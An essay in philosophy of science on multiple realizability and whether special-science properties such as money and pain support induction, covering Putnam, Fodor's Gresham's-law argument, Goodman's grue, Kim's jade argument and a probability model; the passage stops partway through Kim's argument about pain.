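# Multiple realizability and whether special-science properties support induction

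## Special sciences, multiple realization and projectible predicates

Multiple realization occurs when physically very different things have the same property. Money, for example, has taken the form of strings of shell beads, paper notes and signed checks, and no physical or chemical feature distinguishes these from everything that is not money. An eye can be a single chamber behind one lens, as in humans, or a dome of many small facets, as in flies. Pain may also be multiply realized, if people, lizards and octopuses all feel it with their very different nervous systems.

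Multiple realizability raises a problem about induction, the practice of forming expectations about unobserved cases from observed ones. An economist who has studied metal coinage makes predictions about paper currency, and a pharmacologist who finds that a painkiller works in rats expects it to help people. If money, pain and eyes come in many physical forms, we need a reason to expect findings about some cases to hold for others.

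Psychology, biology and economics all depend on their properties supporting induction. Philosophers call them special sciences, meaning sciences other than fundamental physics. At first, multiple realization appeared to favor these sciences, because it seemed to show that they could not be reduced to physics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* dates the influence of that argument from about 1970. In 1992 Jaegwon Kim argued that multiple realization also counts against the special sciences, since a property with many unlike physical forms may support induction no better than jade, a single name for two different minerals.

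### Realization and functional properties

Realization is the relation in which a system has a higher-level property by having some lower-level property, which is the realizer in that case. A pocket calculator adds by way of electrical states in its circuits and a person adds by way of brain states, so very different states realize the same computation. Endicott (2005), in *Multiple Realizability*, describes a given realizer as sufficient but not necessary for the higher-level property, since something else could have realized it.

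Many higher-level properties are functional. A functional property is a second-order property, which means that having it consists in having some other property that plays a specified causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* includes mousetraps and valve lifters among its everyday examples. Something is a mousetrap if it has a mechanism for catching mice, whether that mechanism is a steel spring, a glue board or a tip-up box.

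Not every physical difference amounts to multiple realization in the sense that matters. Two samples of an ideal gas at the same temperature have molecules in different places, moving in different directions, yet in both samples temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. Endicott's formal definition allows for this. Let F be a higher-level property and B a set of lower-level properties. F shows "deep" variability with respect to B when B contains properties G and H such that:

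- F and G can occur together without H, and by law whatever has G has F;
- F and H can occur together without G, and by law whatever has H has F;
- B contains no property K such that, by law, a thing has F if and only if it has K.

The last clause requires that F have no nomically coextensive property K in B, that is, no property that applies to the same things as F in every case the laws of nature allow. This excludes temperature in an ideal gas, because mean kinetic energy is such a K. The effect of the clause depends heavily on what B may contain. If B includes the disjunctive property "is G or is H or is any of the other realizers", there will always be such a K, and multiple realization in the deep sense will never occur. Much of the later dispute is about whether disjunctive properties of this sort are legitimate.

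One test of a property's good standing is whether a science counts it as a kind. A kind is a grouping whose members are alike enough to figure in laws or, on other accounts, to support many inductions. Copper is a kind on any account, while the things that somebody bought on a Tuesday are not. A property's realizers are heterogeneous when they do not belong to one kind at their own level of description. For example, shell beads and banknotes can both serve as money, but they are not one kind in chemistry.

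### Putnam on pain

In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967 as "Psychological Predicates", Hilary Putnam (1975) argued from the physical variety of organisms against the theory that pain is a brain state. Putnam treated the theory as an empirical hypothesis. Its defenders must find a single physical-chemical state of the brain that every organism in pain is in, and that no organism is in without feeling pain. The brains of mammals, reptiles and mollusks must all be capable of the state, since octopuses are mollusks and Putnam was sure they feel pain. No physically possible creature that cannot feel pain may be capable of the state. If life elsewhere in the universe feels pain, the laws of nature must guarantee that the same state occurs there too.

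Putnam granted that evolution might conceivably have produced the same physical correlate of pain everywhere, just as it produced nearly identical structures in the eyes of octopuses and mammals from different kinds of cells. (Eyes can therefore illustrate convergence on a single design, as in Putnam's description of octopuses and mammals, as well as multiple realization, as in flies and humans.) But the brain-state theory covers every psychological state, so a single counterexample would refute it. A critic needs only one predicate, such as "hungry", that applies to both a mammal and an octopus but has a different physical correlate in each. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a predicate exists, though he offered no physiological data on hunger to support this estimate.

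The brain-state theorist can easily avoid the objection by declaring that "the mammal state or the octopus state" is a single physical-chemical state. Putnam dismissed this move as ad hoc without arguing further. Other philosophers have argued for and against his dismissal ever since.

Putnam himself hypothesized that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He described such states using a probabilistic automaton, an abstract machine with a table of instructions. For each combination of an internal state and a set of sensory inputs, the table gives the probability of each next state and each motor output. The table identifies internal states only by their places in this network of relations, so neurons, silicon or anything else could occupy those places. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in the octopus passage Putnam wrote of physical states correlated with pain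 and did not mention realization. The case against the brain-state theory needs only the correlations. The account of realization in terms of second-order properties came later, in a 1970 paper.

In the 1967 paper, Putnam observed that we expect thirst to lead to roughly similar behavior in different species. This is partly an artifact of how we identify thirst, since we would not count an animal as thirsty unless its behavior seemed to aim at drinking. An observer who finds that much agreement in a new species has therefore made no inductive discovery. Induction is needed for effects of thirst that are not part of its definition. If thirst impaired memory in rats, for example, the definition would not settle whether it did so in octopuses. Putnam hoped for psychological laws that hold across species and found this more reasonable than hoping for neurophysiological laws with the same reach,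 but he had no such laws to present.

### Reduction by bridge laws

Putnam argued against a theory of what pain is. The corresponding thesis about whole sciences is that each special science will eventually reduce to physics. The standard account of reduction comes from Ernest Nagel's 1961 book *The Structure of Science*. On Nagel's account, one theory reduces to another when the first theory's laws follow logically from the second's. Since the two theories use different vocabularies, the derivation needs extra premises to connect their terms. Later writers call these premises bridge laws, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nagel himself didn't use the phrase.

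The textbook example is a gas heated in a sealed, rigid vessel, which raises its pressure. To derive this from mechanics, a physicist adds that the gas's temperature is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules and that its pressure is the force of their impacts on each unit of the wall's area. By the laws of mechanics, faster molecules strike the wall harder and more often, so the pressure rises.

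Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, gave the pattern in symbols, with S₁ and S₂ for predicates of the special science and P₁ and P₂ for predicates of physics:

- S₁x → S₂x (a law of the special science)
- S₁x ⇄ P₁x and S₂x ⇄ P₂x (bridge laws)
- P₁x → P₂x (a law of physics)

Anything that is S₁ is P₁ by the first bridge law. P₁ brings about P₂ by the physical law, and anything that is P₂ is S₂ by the second bridge law. The special-science law therefore follows from physics together with the bridge laws. The whole science reduces only if every one of its laws can be derived this way.

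The double arrows make the demand severe because they require a nomically coextensive physical predicate for each special-science predicate. Robert Richardson objected in 1979 that Nagel's account requires less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that one-way links are enough, each running from a physical condition to the higher-level property for which it suffices, and that multiple realization does not threaten such links. With one-way links, a physicist can derive what happens in each physically described case. But to derive a law about everything that is S₁, the physicist also needs the premise that there are no other cases, and that premise contains a long disjunction. Some reductionists settle instead for local reduction, which derives the higher-level theory separately for each species or type of structure.

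### Fodor's argument from Gresham's law

Fodor thought that philosophers favored reductionism largely because they confused it with token physicalism, the weaker claim that every event the sciences talk about is a physical event. (A token is a particular occurrence, and a type is what several occurrences share. The row of numerals 1 1 2 contains three tokens of two types.) Reductionism adds that every kind in a special science corresponds to a kind in physics. Fodor wanted to keep token physicalism without this further claim.

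Fodor used "kind" to mean, roughly, what a predicate picks out when it appears in the laws of some science. Many true descriptions don't pick out kinds in this sense. For example, many events consist of moving something to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about them. Fodor admitted that this definition explains one unclear notion in terms of another. People who disagree about what counts as a kind will probably also disagree about what counts as a law, and he knew of no way to avoid this circularity.

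Fodor's main example was Gresham's law, the generalization that bad money drives out good. When two coins have the same face value and one contains more precious metal, people spend the poorer coin and hoard the better one. Fodor did not vouch for the law, and said that any true generalization of economics would serve. Every monetary exchange is a physical event and falls under physical laws. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads used as currency in colonial North America), some dollar bills, and some signing a check. A physical description that covered them all would have to be "wildly disjunctive", a list of items joined by "or" with nothing in common that would interest a physicist.

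Fodor thought it very unlikely that the list amounts to a physical kind. He wrote that it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if a kind like monetary exchange coincided with a physical kind. He imagined an immortal "econophysicist" who looks back over the completed history of the universe and finds a physical predicate true of all monetary exchanges and of nothing else. Such a predicate must exist if token physicalism is right, but only a count of the cases could show that the match holds, and there is almost no chance that the predicate would appear in a law of physics. A bridge law must also cover the systems of money that people could have devised but never did, and Fodor could see no physical predicate that would cover them.

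These were judgments of likelihood, and Fodor said his reasons were not meant to be conclusive. They are most convincing for money, because people largely decide what to accept as payment. He had less evidence for psychology. By his account, firm data in 1974 supported at most very rough matches between types of psychological state and types of neurological state. The psychologist Karl Lashley had held that nervous systems achieve a given psychological end by various neural means. Fodor also thought it increasingly likely that automata without neurons could satisfy psychological predicates.

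In place of reduction he offered a looser picture, in which the physical side of a bridge statement may be a disjunction of unlike predicates. He drew it as a diagram with one law at the top and many below, which in outline is this:

```
Special-science law:    S₁x  ------------------->  S₂x

Physical disjunctions:  P₁x or P₂x ... or Pₙx      P*₁x or P*₂x ... or P*ₙx

Physical laws:          P₁x -> P*₁x
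                        P₂x -> P*₂x
                        ...
                        Pₙx -> P*ₙx
```

The pairing in the lower rows is a simplification, since each P need only lead to some P* or other. In the case of Gresham's law, S₁ might be the circulation of good and bad money at the same face value, and S₂ the disappearance of the good money. P₁ is a physical description of how this situation arises in one community, with its particular metals and habits, and P₂ is a description of how it arises in another. Different physical laws lead from P₁ and P₂ to outcomes that an economist would describe in the same words.

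The physical laws can be joined into one statement, with all the P's before the arrow and all the P*'s after it. This statement is true if its parts are true, but Fodor denied that it is a law. He thought it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat, but not a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. A philosopher who disagrees must give up the idea that the predicates in laws are the ones that pick out kinds. The example is persuasive partly because sunlight and friction have so little to do with each other. The physical forms of money are at least all money, so the example alone does not show how odd their disjunction is.

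An economist could instead recognize as many kinds of money as there are physical realizations of it. Fodor said the resulting generalizations would have no exceptions, but only because there would be no generalizations left to state about money as such. Economists do better to keep the broad kind, though they then have to accept ceteris paribus laws, which hold other things being equal and so allow some exceptions, instead of strict laws, which allow none.

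An example from Zenon Pylyshyn, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how a physiological explanation can miss a psychological generalization. A pedestrian sees a car accident, rushes to a telephone booth and dials a 9 and then a 1. Almost anybody can predict that the next digit will be another 1, based on what the pedestrian saw, already knew and now intends. People can learn the emergency number, notice an accident and press a button in indefinitely many ways, and the physiological events involved are often unrelated. A physiologist who traced one sequence of nerve impulses and muscle contractions would explain that sequence but miss the generalization that also covers the others.

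Fodor concluded that economics is not reducible to physics and that psychology is unlikely to reduce to neurology. Philosophers now call this the autonomy of the special sciences, though the 1974 paper does not use the word. In a weak sense, autonomy is independence in concepts and evidence, so economists can define money and test Gresham's law without consulting a physicist. Fodor had in mind a stronger sense, independence in kinds and laws. He wrote that there are special sciences "because of the way the world is put together", and he rejected the suggestion that we have psychology only because neurons are small and out of sight.

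He ended with a challenge to reductionists, who suppose that things of different physical kinds can have no "projectible descriptions in common". Any two things, however unlike in structure, share indefinitely many properties, and he asked why some of these should not support laws. The question is fair, but it does not establish that any of them do. Shared properties, such as being near the Eiffel Tower, are easy to find. To answer the reductionist, one has to show that a particular shared property, such as being money or being in pain, supports inferences from one case to the next.

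### Green, grue and the coins in a pocket

The term "projectible" comes from Nelson Goodman, author of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A generalization is projectible when its observed instances support projecting it, that is, extending it to unobserved cases. Philosophers also apply the word, more loosely, to the predicates in such a generalization.

The sentences "all copper conducts electricity" and "all the coins in my pocket are copper" may both be true, but they differ in how well a few examples support them. A few successful tests on copper wire give us reason to expect the next piece of copper to conduct. Taking three copper coins out of the pocket gives us little reason to expect the fourth to be copper, unless we know something about how the coins got there. The only sure way to establish the sentence about coins is to check every coin in the pocket. The sentences also differ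 in hypothetical cases, since this plastic spoon would conduct electricity if it were copper, but a silver dollar would still be silver if it were in the pocket. Philosophers call the sentence about copper lawlike, meaning that it is fit to be a law if it is true, and the sentence about coins accidental.

Fodor's econophysicist has a physical predicate that fits every monetary exchange there has ever been. This gives no reason to think that the predicate would have fitted one more, just as finding that everything in a pocket fits a description gives no reason to think that another item would have fitted it.

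Goodman's best-known example shows how hard it is to say what makes the difference. An object is *grue* if it is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. All the emeralds examined so far are green, so they are also all grue. If observed instances support a generalization, then these emeralds support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". Yet the two generalizations give conflicting predictions about emeralds not examined before t, because the first implies that they are blue and the second that they are green. (No emerald changes color in this example.) Nobody would make the grue prediction, and the problem is to explain why it is a bad one.

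An "or" in a predicate's definition is not enough to disqualify the predicate from induction, because whether the "or" appears depends on the vocabulary from which the definition starts. Goodman used this point to answer the objection that "grue" is a contrived disjunction with a date in it, whereas "green" is simple. He introduced a companion predicate, *bleen*, which applies to an object if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" could define our word "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so to them "green" would be the disjunction with a date in it. Fodor's complaint against the physical list for money therefore has to be that its items do not form a kind for physics, and not simply that it is a list. This is why so much of his argument depends on the link between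 kinds and laws.

Goodman's own solution appealed to the past use of predicates. People have repeatedly projected "green" but not "grue", and he called this record of past projection entrenchment. He held that when two generalizations fit the evidence equally well but conflict, we should prefer the one with the better entrenched predicates. By this standard "money" and "pain" are well entrenched, since merchants and physicians were making predictions with them long before there was any physical theory of either. But because entrenchment is a fact about speakers, it does not explain why predictions with "green" keep coming true, or why a predicate that has worked for systems built one way should be reliable for systems built another way.

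In the 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", W. V. Quine argued that projectible predicates are those true of all and only the things of a kind, and that things form a kind through their similarity. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if the mismatched pair are both grue. This raises the question of why anyone should trust the human sense of similarity. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine called that sense an animal endowment and presumably a product of natural selection, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature well enough for our simplest inductions to succeed. Standards of similarity also shift as a person matures, and in theoretical science they come to depend on hypotheses rather than appearance, which is why zoologists class whales with mammals despite how whales look.

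The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi similarly describes scientists revising their categories until the members share important properties, by which he means projectible ones that help explain other things. Philosophers disagree about how closely natural kinds are tied to projectibility. In *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds* (2023), Valero says that most theories make projectibility necessary but not sufficient for a natural kind, and defends the simpler view that a kind is natural just to the degree that it is projectible.

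Quine's account supports Fodor up to a point. If theory sets the standard of similarity, an economist may count shells and banknotes as similar because they play the same part in exchange, and the physicist's standard has no special authority over that judgment. But things that are similar in one respect may differ in others. All mousetraps catch mice, but someone who had studied only spring traps and concluded that all mousetraps snap shut would be wrong about glue boards. An inference from a shared role to a further property is good only if there is some reason why things that share the role also share the property.

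Fodor came near to this point while discussing evidence for token physicalism. He wrote that neurological events of different types could still be identical in the respects that matter to their psychological classification, such as their effects on behavior. Neurology might explain why, and if it could not, some more basic science might. He did not work out such an explanation for pain or for money. Without one, we have little reason to expect a new realizer to behave like the familiar ones, except that predictions about pain or money in general have succeeded in the past.

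## Kim's argument from jade

Fodor's case against reduction depends on the claim that a long disjunction of physical realizers is not a kind. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted the claim but thought Fodor had given no good reason for it. Kim took his own reason from the theory of induction, and his main example was jade.

### A circle in Fodor's account

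Kim found two assumptions behind Fodor's argument. One is that reducing psychology to physics requires a nomically coextensive physical kind for each psychological kind. The other is that a disjunction of heterogeneous kinds is not itself a kind.

Suppose that pain is realized by one brain state in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. The disjunctive predicate "is in the human state, the reptile state or the Martian state" then applies to everything in pain and to nothing else. A reductionist could concede that the property this predicate expresses is not a physical kind and still identify pain with that property. Kim saw nothing obviously improper in reducing a kind to a property that only a disjunctive predicate expresses.

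Fodor might answer that the identification would ruin the laws of psychology. If it is a law that pain causes anxiety, the reductionist must rewrite it as a statement that the human state or the reptile state or the Martian state causes anxiety. The rewritten statement is not a law, because its disjunctive predicate does not pick out a kind. Kim thought this a plausible start but suspected it was circular. Fodor defines kinds as whatever figures in laws, so the disjunction is not a kind only because statements like the rewritten one are not laws. Calling the disjunction "wildly disjunctive" does not explain why it is not a kind.

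Fodor had admitted that he defined "kind" and "law" in terms of each other. That is often harmless. For example, we can explain "parent" and "child" by each other because we have other ways of telling who is whose parent. But there seemed to be no other way of telling whether a physical disjunction is a kind.

One possible response is to require that a disjunction appear in laws at its own level before anyone uses it to reduce a higher-level kind. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, argued that this requirement excludes nothing. If a psychological law holds in every case the laws of nature allow, then so does the physical statement formed by replacing each psychological term with the disjunction of its realizers. A physicist could add that statement to physics. Denying that it would then be a law of physics presupposes that the disjunctions are not kinds.

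Fodor had also warned that anyone who allows disjunctions in laws loses the connection between laws and kinds, and then needs a new account of what a kind is. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, compared this warning to Pascal's wager because it shows that allowing disjunctive laws has unwelcome consequences, not that laws can't be disjunctive. Sober also doubted that laws must be free of disjunctions. It is a law that water at a certain pressure boils at any temperature above 100°C, and this law could be written as "water boils at 101°C, or at 102°C, and so on." Defenders of Fodor can reply that water boils by the same kind of process at all these temperatures, while the realizers of pain may produce their effects by different processes. Sober granted the difference but could not see why it should keep a disjunction out of laws. Kim's jade example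 (1992) suggests a reason. Not every disjunction lets us predict untested cases from tested ones, as we can when we use tests at 101°C and 110°C to predict what will happen at 120°C.

### Green jade

Longy writes in *Do we need two notions of natural kind ...?* that the word "jade" behaved in every way like the name of a natural kind until the 1860s. It now covers two minerals with different chemical structures, jadeite and nephrite. Kim considered the generalization that jade is green. Because every piece of jade is one mineral or the other, this amounts to saying that jadeite is green and nephrite is green. Kim supposed that both of these are laws and asked whether "jade is green" might be a law as well.

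"All jade is green" resembles a law in some respects. It has the form "all Fs are G", as many laws do. It also supports counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if things were different. If the pebble in your hand were jade, it would be either jadeite or nephrite, and in either case it would be green by law.

"Jade is green" has a problem with projectibility. If it is a law, each green piece of jade should make us more confident that the next piece will be green.

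Suppose that geologists have recorded millions of green samples of jade and none of any other color. They then re-examine their records and find that all the samples were jadeite. Each sample is still a piece of jade and still green, so each is still a positive instance of "jade is green". Yet the geologists would be wrong to go on treating that generalization as well confirmed. They have excellent evidence about jadeite and none about nephrite. Kim's explanation was that jadeite and nephrite are both nomic kinds, meaning kinds that figure in laws, while jade is only a disjunction of the two and not a nomic kind itself. (He noted that David Owens had made similar points in a 1989 paper on disjunctive laws.)

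Density is a better property for the example than color. Jade is not always green, and the dictionary that Block consulted defined jade partly by its pale green or white appearance. If people refuse to call a stone jade unless it looks right, they know something about the color of nephrite before they examine any, just as we know without induction that thirsty animals try to drink. Jadeite has a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimeter and nephrite about 3.0. A geologist who had measured the density of a million pieces of jadeite and no nephrite would have a precise figure for jade that was wrong for nephrite.

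Kim also explained why chemical differences matter here when other differences do not. Many of a mineral's important properties depend on its microstructure, so classifying minerals by chemical structure explains much about how samples behave. Samples may also differ in who dug them up, but that gives no reason to expect them to differ in density.

### The argument from "F" to "F or H"

Kim added a general proof that disjunctive predicates cannot all be projectible. Let F, H and G be any predicates.

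1. Many observed Fs have all been G, and "all Fs are G" is well confirmed.
2. Each of these Fs is also a thing that is F or H, so it is a positive instance of "everything that is F or H is G".
3. If disjunctive predicates are projectible in general, these instances make "everything that is F or H is G" well confirmed too.
4. "Everything that is F or H is G" entails "all Hs are G".
5. Whatever a well-confirmed statement entails is itself well confirmed.
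6. Therefore "all Hs are G" is well confirmed, although nobody has examined an H.

Block gave a medical version. Suppose that 50,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis have taken ibuprofen, that it relieved the symptoms of every one, and that this is good evidence that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis. Every one of these patients also "has arthritis or lupus", where lupus is an arbitrary choice of second disease. If this predicate were projectible, the patients' records would strongly support the claim that ibuprofen helps everyone who has arthritis or lupus, and would therefore support the claim that it helps people with lupus, even though the records contain no information about lupus.

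The method works for any H. If F is copper and H is rubber, it implies that tests on copper wire confirm that rubber conducts electricity. They don't, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must be false. Kim rejected the assumption that disjunctive predicates are projectible in general.

That conclusion allows that some disjunctive predicates are projectible, and the proof does not identify which ones are. To apply the proof to arthritis and lupus, we must already agree that evidence about one disease is no evidence about the other, and likewise for jadeite and nephrite. The proof shows that we cannot get evidence about nephrite merely by calling our jadeite samples "jade", but it leaves open whether jadeite might be evidence about nephrite for some other reason.

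### Whether confirmation extends to consequences

The most disputable step in the proof is the fifth, that whatever a well-confirmed statement entails is itself well confirmed. It resembles the special consequence condition, a principle Carl Hempel defended in the 1940s. Under that principle, evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms whatever the hypothesis entails.

Hempel's principle fails if "confirms" means "makes more probable". Suppose someone draws a card from a full deck and tells you only that it is red. The probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, but the probability that it is an ace stays the same, because 4 in 52 equals 2 in 26. The evidence therefore confirms that the card is the ace of hearts without confirming that it is an ace, even though the first entails the second.

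Block described a worse result, the tacking paradox. If we combine Hempel's principle with the idea that a theory gains support whenever its predictions come true, anything could confirm anything. For example, we can tack the unrelated claim that it will rain in Lima tomorrow onto the theory that all copper conducts electricity. The enlarged theory still predicts that a given copper wire will conduct. When the wire conducts, the enlarged theory gains support, and by Hempel's principle so does the claim about rain.

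Kim was aware of the dispute and said in a footnote that he was not relying on Hempel's principle. His own principle is about statements that are already well confirmed. Suppose a statement is well confirmed when its probability, given all our evidence, is at least 0.95. If one statement entails another, the second is true whenever the first is, so it is at least as probable. On this reading, Kim's principle is a theorem of probability.

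Kim also concluded that observations of Fs would confirm "all Hs are G". His principle alone does not establish this, since "all Hs are G" might already have been highly probable. But if its probability was below 0.95 before anyone observed the Fs and above 0.95 afterward, and nothing else changed, then the observations must have raised it. Block's lupus example fits this case, because nobody begins with a strong opinion about whether ibuprofen helps with a disease picked at random.

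The same reading explains the problem with jade. "Jade is green" entails "nephrite is green", so it can't be more probable than "nephrite is green". However much green jadeite geologists collect, the probability of "jade is green" will not reach 0.95 while the color of nephrite remains in doubt. The green jadeite does raise that probability, because it removes one way the statement could have been false. In this sense, the samples confirm the generalization, but they don't support the part of it that concerns nephrite.

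Block explained "well confirmed" similarly, as requiring evidence that bears on all of a generalization. He acknowledged that the principle, on this reading, is close to the conclusion that heterogeneous disjunctions are unprojectible, but he did not think this mattered if the principle is true. But the proof then adds little to the examples. Someone who thinks jadeite is good evidence about nephrite will say that the samples do bear on the whole generalization, and the proof gives them no reason to think otherwise.

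### African and non-African emeralds

Kim considered the objection that his argument would discredit every law. Every emerald is either African or non-African, so "All emeralds are green" is equivalent to two generalizations, one about each group. If that were enough to make a predicate unprojectible, no predicate would be projectible, because we can divide any class in two.

Kim replied that "African emerald or non-African emerald" picks out a nomic kind, emerald. Disjunctive predicates cause trouble when the kinds they combine are heterogeneous, so that the instances lack the similarity we expect among members of a single kind, not simply because they are disjunctive. We believe that African and non-African emeralds are similar in the relevant way, and that jadeite and nephrite are not. Kim connected this with the old maxim that similar things behave in similar ways.

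He added that properties are not disjunctive in themselves, because a disjunctive predicate can express any property. But even if being P and being Q are both properties, there may be no property of being P or Q. This fits the lesson of Goodman's "grue", that we cannot identify a bad predicate by the form of its definition.

The reply succeeds, but it makes the argument depend on jadeite and nephrite being dissimilar, rather than on "jade" being a disjunction. We can discover whether they are dissimilar only by studying the stones. Kim's definition of heterogeneity does not help us discover this. In a footnote he suggested calling two kinds heterogeneous just when their disjunction is not a kind, which makes it trivially true that a disjunction of heterogeneous kinds is not a kind. To find out whether a particular disjunction is heterogeneous, we have to ask whether evidence about one part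 is evidence about the other.

Whether samples of jade support a generalization about all jade depends on what else we know. Kim allowed that people who did not know that jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, could reasonably have regarded "jade is green" as a well-confirmed law. A jeweler of 1850 who had seen only jadeite, and who believed that jade was a single substance, had good reason to expect the next piece of jade to resemble the others. A modern jeweler who has the same samples but knows that the next piece is nephrite, a different mineral, has much less reason to expect this.

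### Biased samples

One may also object that the fault in Kim's story lies with the sample, not the predicate. The geologists wanted to know about jade but looked at only one sort. Similarly, in the usual textbook story, the *Literary Digest* got a presidential election badly wrong because it chose people to poll from its own subscribers, telephone books and car registrations, which gave it too many wealthy Republicans. (*Sample representation in the social sciences* notes that a later writer disputed this and blamed the failure on the people who did not reply.) Nobody concludes from the story that "American voter" is a bad predicate for induction, only that the magazine needed a better sample, and perhaps the geologists needed one too.

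After work by Jerzy Neyman in 1934, survey researchers came to prefer random sampling as the remedy. This would work for jade. If one percent of all jade were not green, a random sample of 1,000 pieces would be entirely green only about once in 23,000 attempts. Geologists who drew such a sample and found it all green could be confident that nearly all jade is green, even if jade were ten minerals instead of two.

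Block's retelling of the jade example is especially open to this objection. He imagined sending an assistant to fetch samples of jade, all of which turn out to be green, and held that we should not draw a conclusion about jade because the samples might all be jadeite. But the mere possibility gives us little reason for doubt. If the assistant picked 20 pieces at random from a shop with equal amounts of each mineral, the chance that all 20 were jadeite would be about one in a million. In Kim's version, the geologists have discovered that they examined no nephrite, which is a much better reason for doubt.

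The objection shows that a good sample can support a generalization about jade, but not that "jade" is as useful for induction as "copper". A random sample supports conclusions about any collection, even the coins in a pocket or the things somebody bought on a Tuesday. Sober similarly remarks that later work on confirmation has cast considerable doubt on the idea that all and only lawlike statements gain support from their instances. If induction relied only on random sampling, projectibility could not distinguish kinds from other groupings.

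Scientists can often generalize without a random sample. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, pointed out that a chemist who has measured the boiling point of one pure sample of diethyl ether has found the boiling point of diethyl ether. The chemist may repeat the measurement in case of error, but not because another sample might boil at a different temperature. Chemists know from experience with other compounds that pure samples of a compound are alike in this respect, so a single bottle from one supplier is enough, even though it is far from a random sample.

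A collection made up entirely of African emeralds is biased, but the bias is harmless if we want to know how dense emeralds are, because an emerald's continent of origin does not affect its density. Bias toward jadeite is harmful when we want to know the density of jade, because jadeite and nephrite differ in density. To decide whether a biased sample is good enough, we need to know whether the cases we left out differ from the others in a way that affects the property we are studying. Kim needed to know the same thing about similarity, so the objection does not remove his problem.

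Random sampling also has a limit that matters for the special sciences. It supports conclusions only about the collection sampled. An economist can sample the currencies now in use but not future ones, and a generalization about money is supposed to cover both. To extend the generalization to a new realizer, we have to rely on some connection between it and the old ones.

### A probability model

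A calculation shows what such a connection would have to do. Let J be the statement that all jadeite is green and N the statement that all nephrite is green. "Jade is green" is then the conjunction "J and N". The table gives two ways a geologist might assign probabilities to the possibilities before examining any stones. In both, J and N each have a probability of 0.5.

| | Unconnected | Connected |
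|---|---|---|
| J and N both true | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Only J true | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Only N true | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Neither true | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Probability of N after learning J | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Suppose the geologist learns that J is true. This rules out the two possibilities in which J is false. In the unconnected case, the two remaining possibilities each had a probability of 0.25, so each now has a probability of 0.5. The probability of "J and N" has doubled from 0.25 to 0.5, but the probability of N is still 0.5. As in Kim's jade example, the geologist is now more confident that jade is green but exactly as confident as before that nephrite is.

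In the connected case, the remaining possibilities had probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, so "J and N" now has a probability of 0.4 divided by 0.5, which is 0.8. The probability of N has therefore risen from 0.5 to 0.8. Jadeite is good evidence about nephrite here, even though jade is still two minerals and "jade" is still equivalent to a disjunction.

The result does not require J to be certain, and no finite number of samples would make it so. Suppose that the samples raise the probability of J only to 0.9, and that they bear on nephrite only through J. In the unconnected case, the probability of N stays at 0.5. In the connected case, N has a probability of 0.8 if J is true and 0.2 if J is false, so its overall probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74.

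The model also shows that a useful test of projectibility has to specify that the next case has the other realizer. Block calls a generalization projectible if finding that one A is B gives us some justification, however small, for expecting the next A to be B. Suppose each mineral is either entirely green or entirely some other color, and the next piece of jade is equally likely to be jadeite or nephrite. In the unconnected case, learning J raises the probability that the next piece will be green from 0.5 to 0.75, but only because that piece might be more jadeite. Even "has arthritis or lupus" would pass a test that didn't specify the other realizer, provided that the next patient might have arthritis.

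The calculation does not treat the word "or" as special. Sober said that disjunctiveness likewise has no special meaning in Bayesian theories of confirmation, which represent degrees of support as probabilities. The two columns differ only because the geologist's starting probabilities differ. The model does not determine which column to use, so the geologist needs information about the minerals to choose.

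Arguments by analogy also depend on similarity. *Confirmation based on analogical inference* gives the standard form, in which one premise is that something holds in a first case and another is that the first case is similar to a second. Without the premise about similarity, nothing follows about the second case. A shared name is a poor substitute for that premise, since the name "jade" may reflect only a likeness that people noticed before they knew any chemistry.

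A geologist could have a better reason. Suppose that the same impurity turns both minerals green, and that both form in rock that contains it. Green jadeite would then be evidence of the impurity, and so evidence about the color of nephrite. The two minerals would still be different chemical kinds, and their densities would have to be measured separately. Kim is right that a difference in microstructure is often a reason to withhold an inference, but two different structures may share the feature that produces a given effect. Heterogeneous realizers can therefore support induction about some properties and not about others, and Block thought that jade supports a little induction.

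Millikan would require more than a correlation. On her account, nephrite and jadeite share many properties, but each has them for different reasons. If someone correctly infers a property of jadeite from nephrite, the conclusion is not true because of any nature the two minerals share. She concluded that no empirical science could have jade as its subject. In the unconnected column, N may well be true, and a geologist who inferred it from J would then be right by luck. A long run of such successes would suggest that the minerals are connected, but until someone found the connection, we would not know how far to trust it with a third kind of jade. Kim believed that a psychologist who studies pain in humans and makes predictions about Martians is in the same position.

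## Whether pain is like jade

Kim moved from jade to pain by way of a view that many of his opponents hold. According to many functionalists, pain is a second-order property: to be in pain is to have some other property that meets a certain specification, which Kim called H. It gives the typical causes and effects of pain and its relations to other mental states. H might require, for example, a state that injury brings about and that makes the sufferer want relief. Kim supposed that only his three states, in humans, reptiles and Martians, meet H. Together with Block's restatement of it, the argument has these steps:

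1. Being in pain is having some property that meets H.
2. The human state, the reptile state and the Martian state are all the properties that meet H, so being in pain is the same property as being in one of these three states.
3. If two properties are nomically coextensive, either both are projectible or neither is.
4. The property of being in one of the three states is not projectible.
5. Therefore pain is not projectible.

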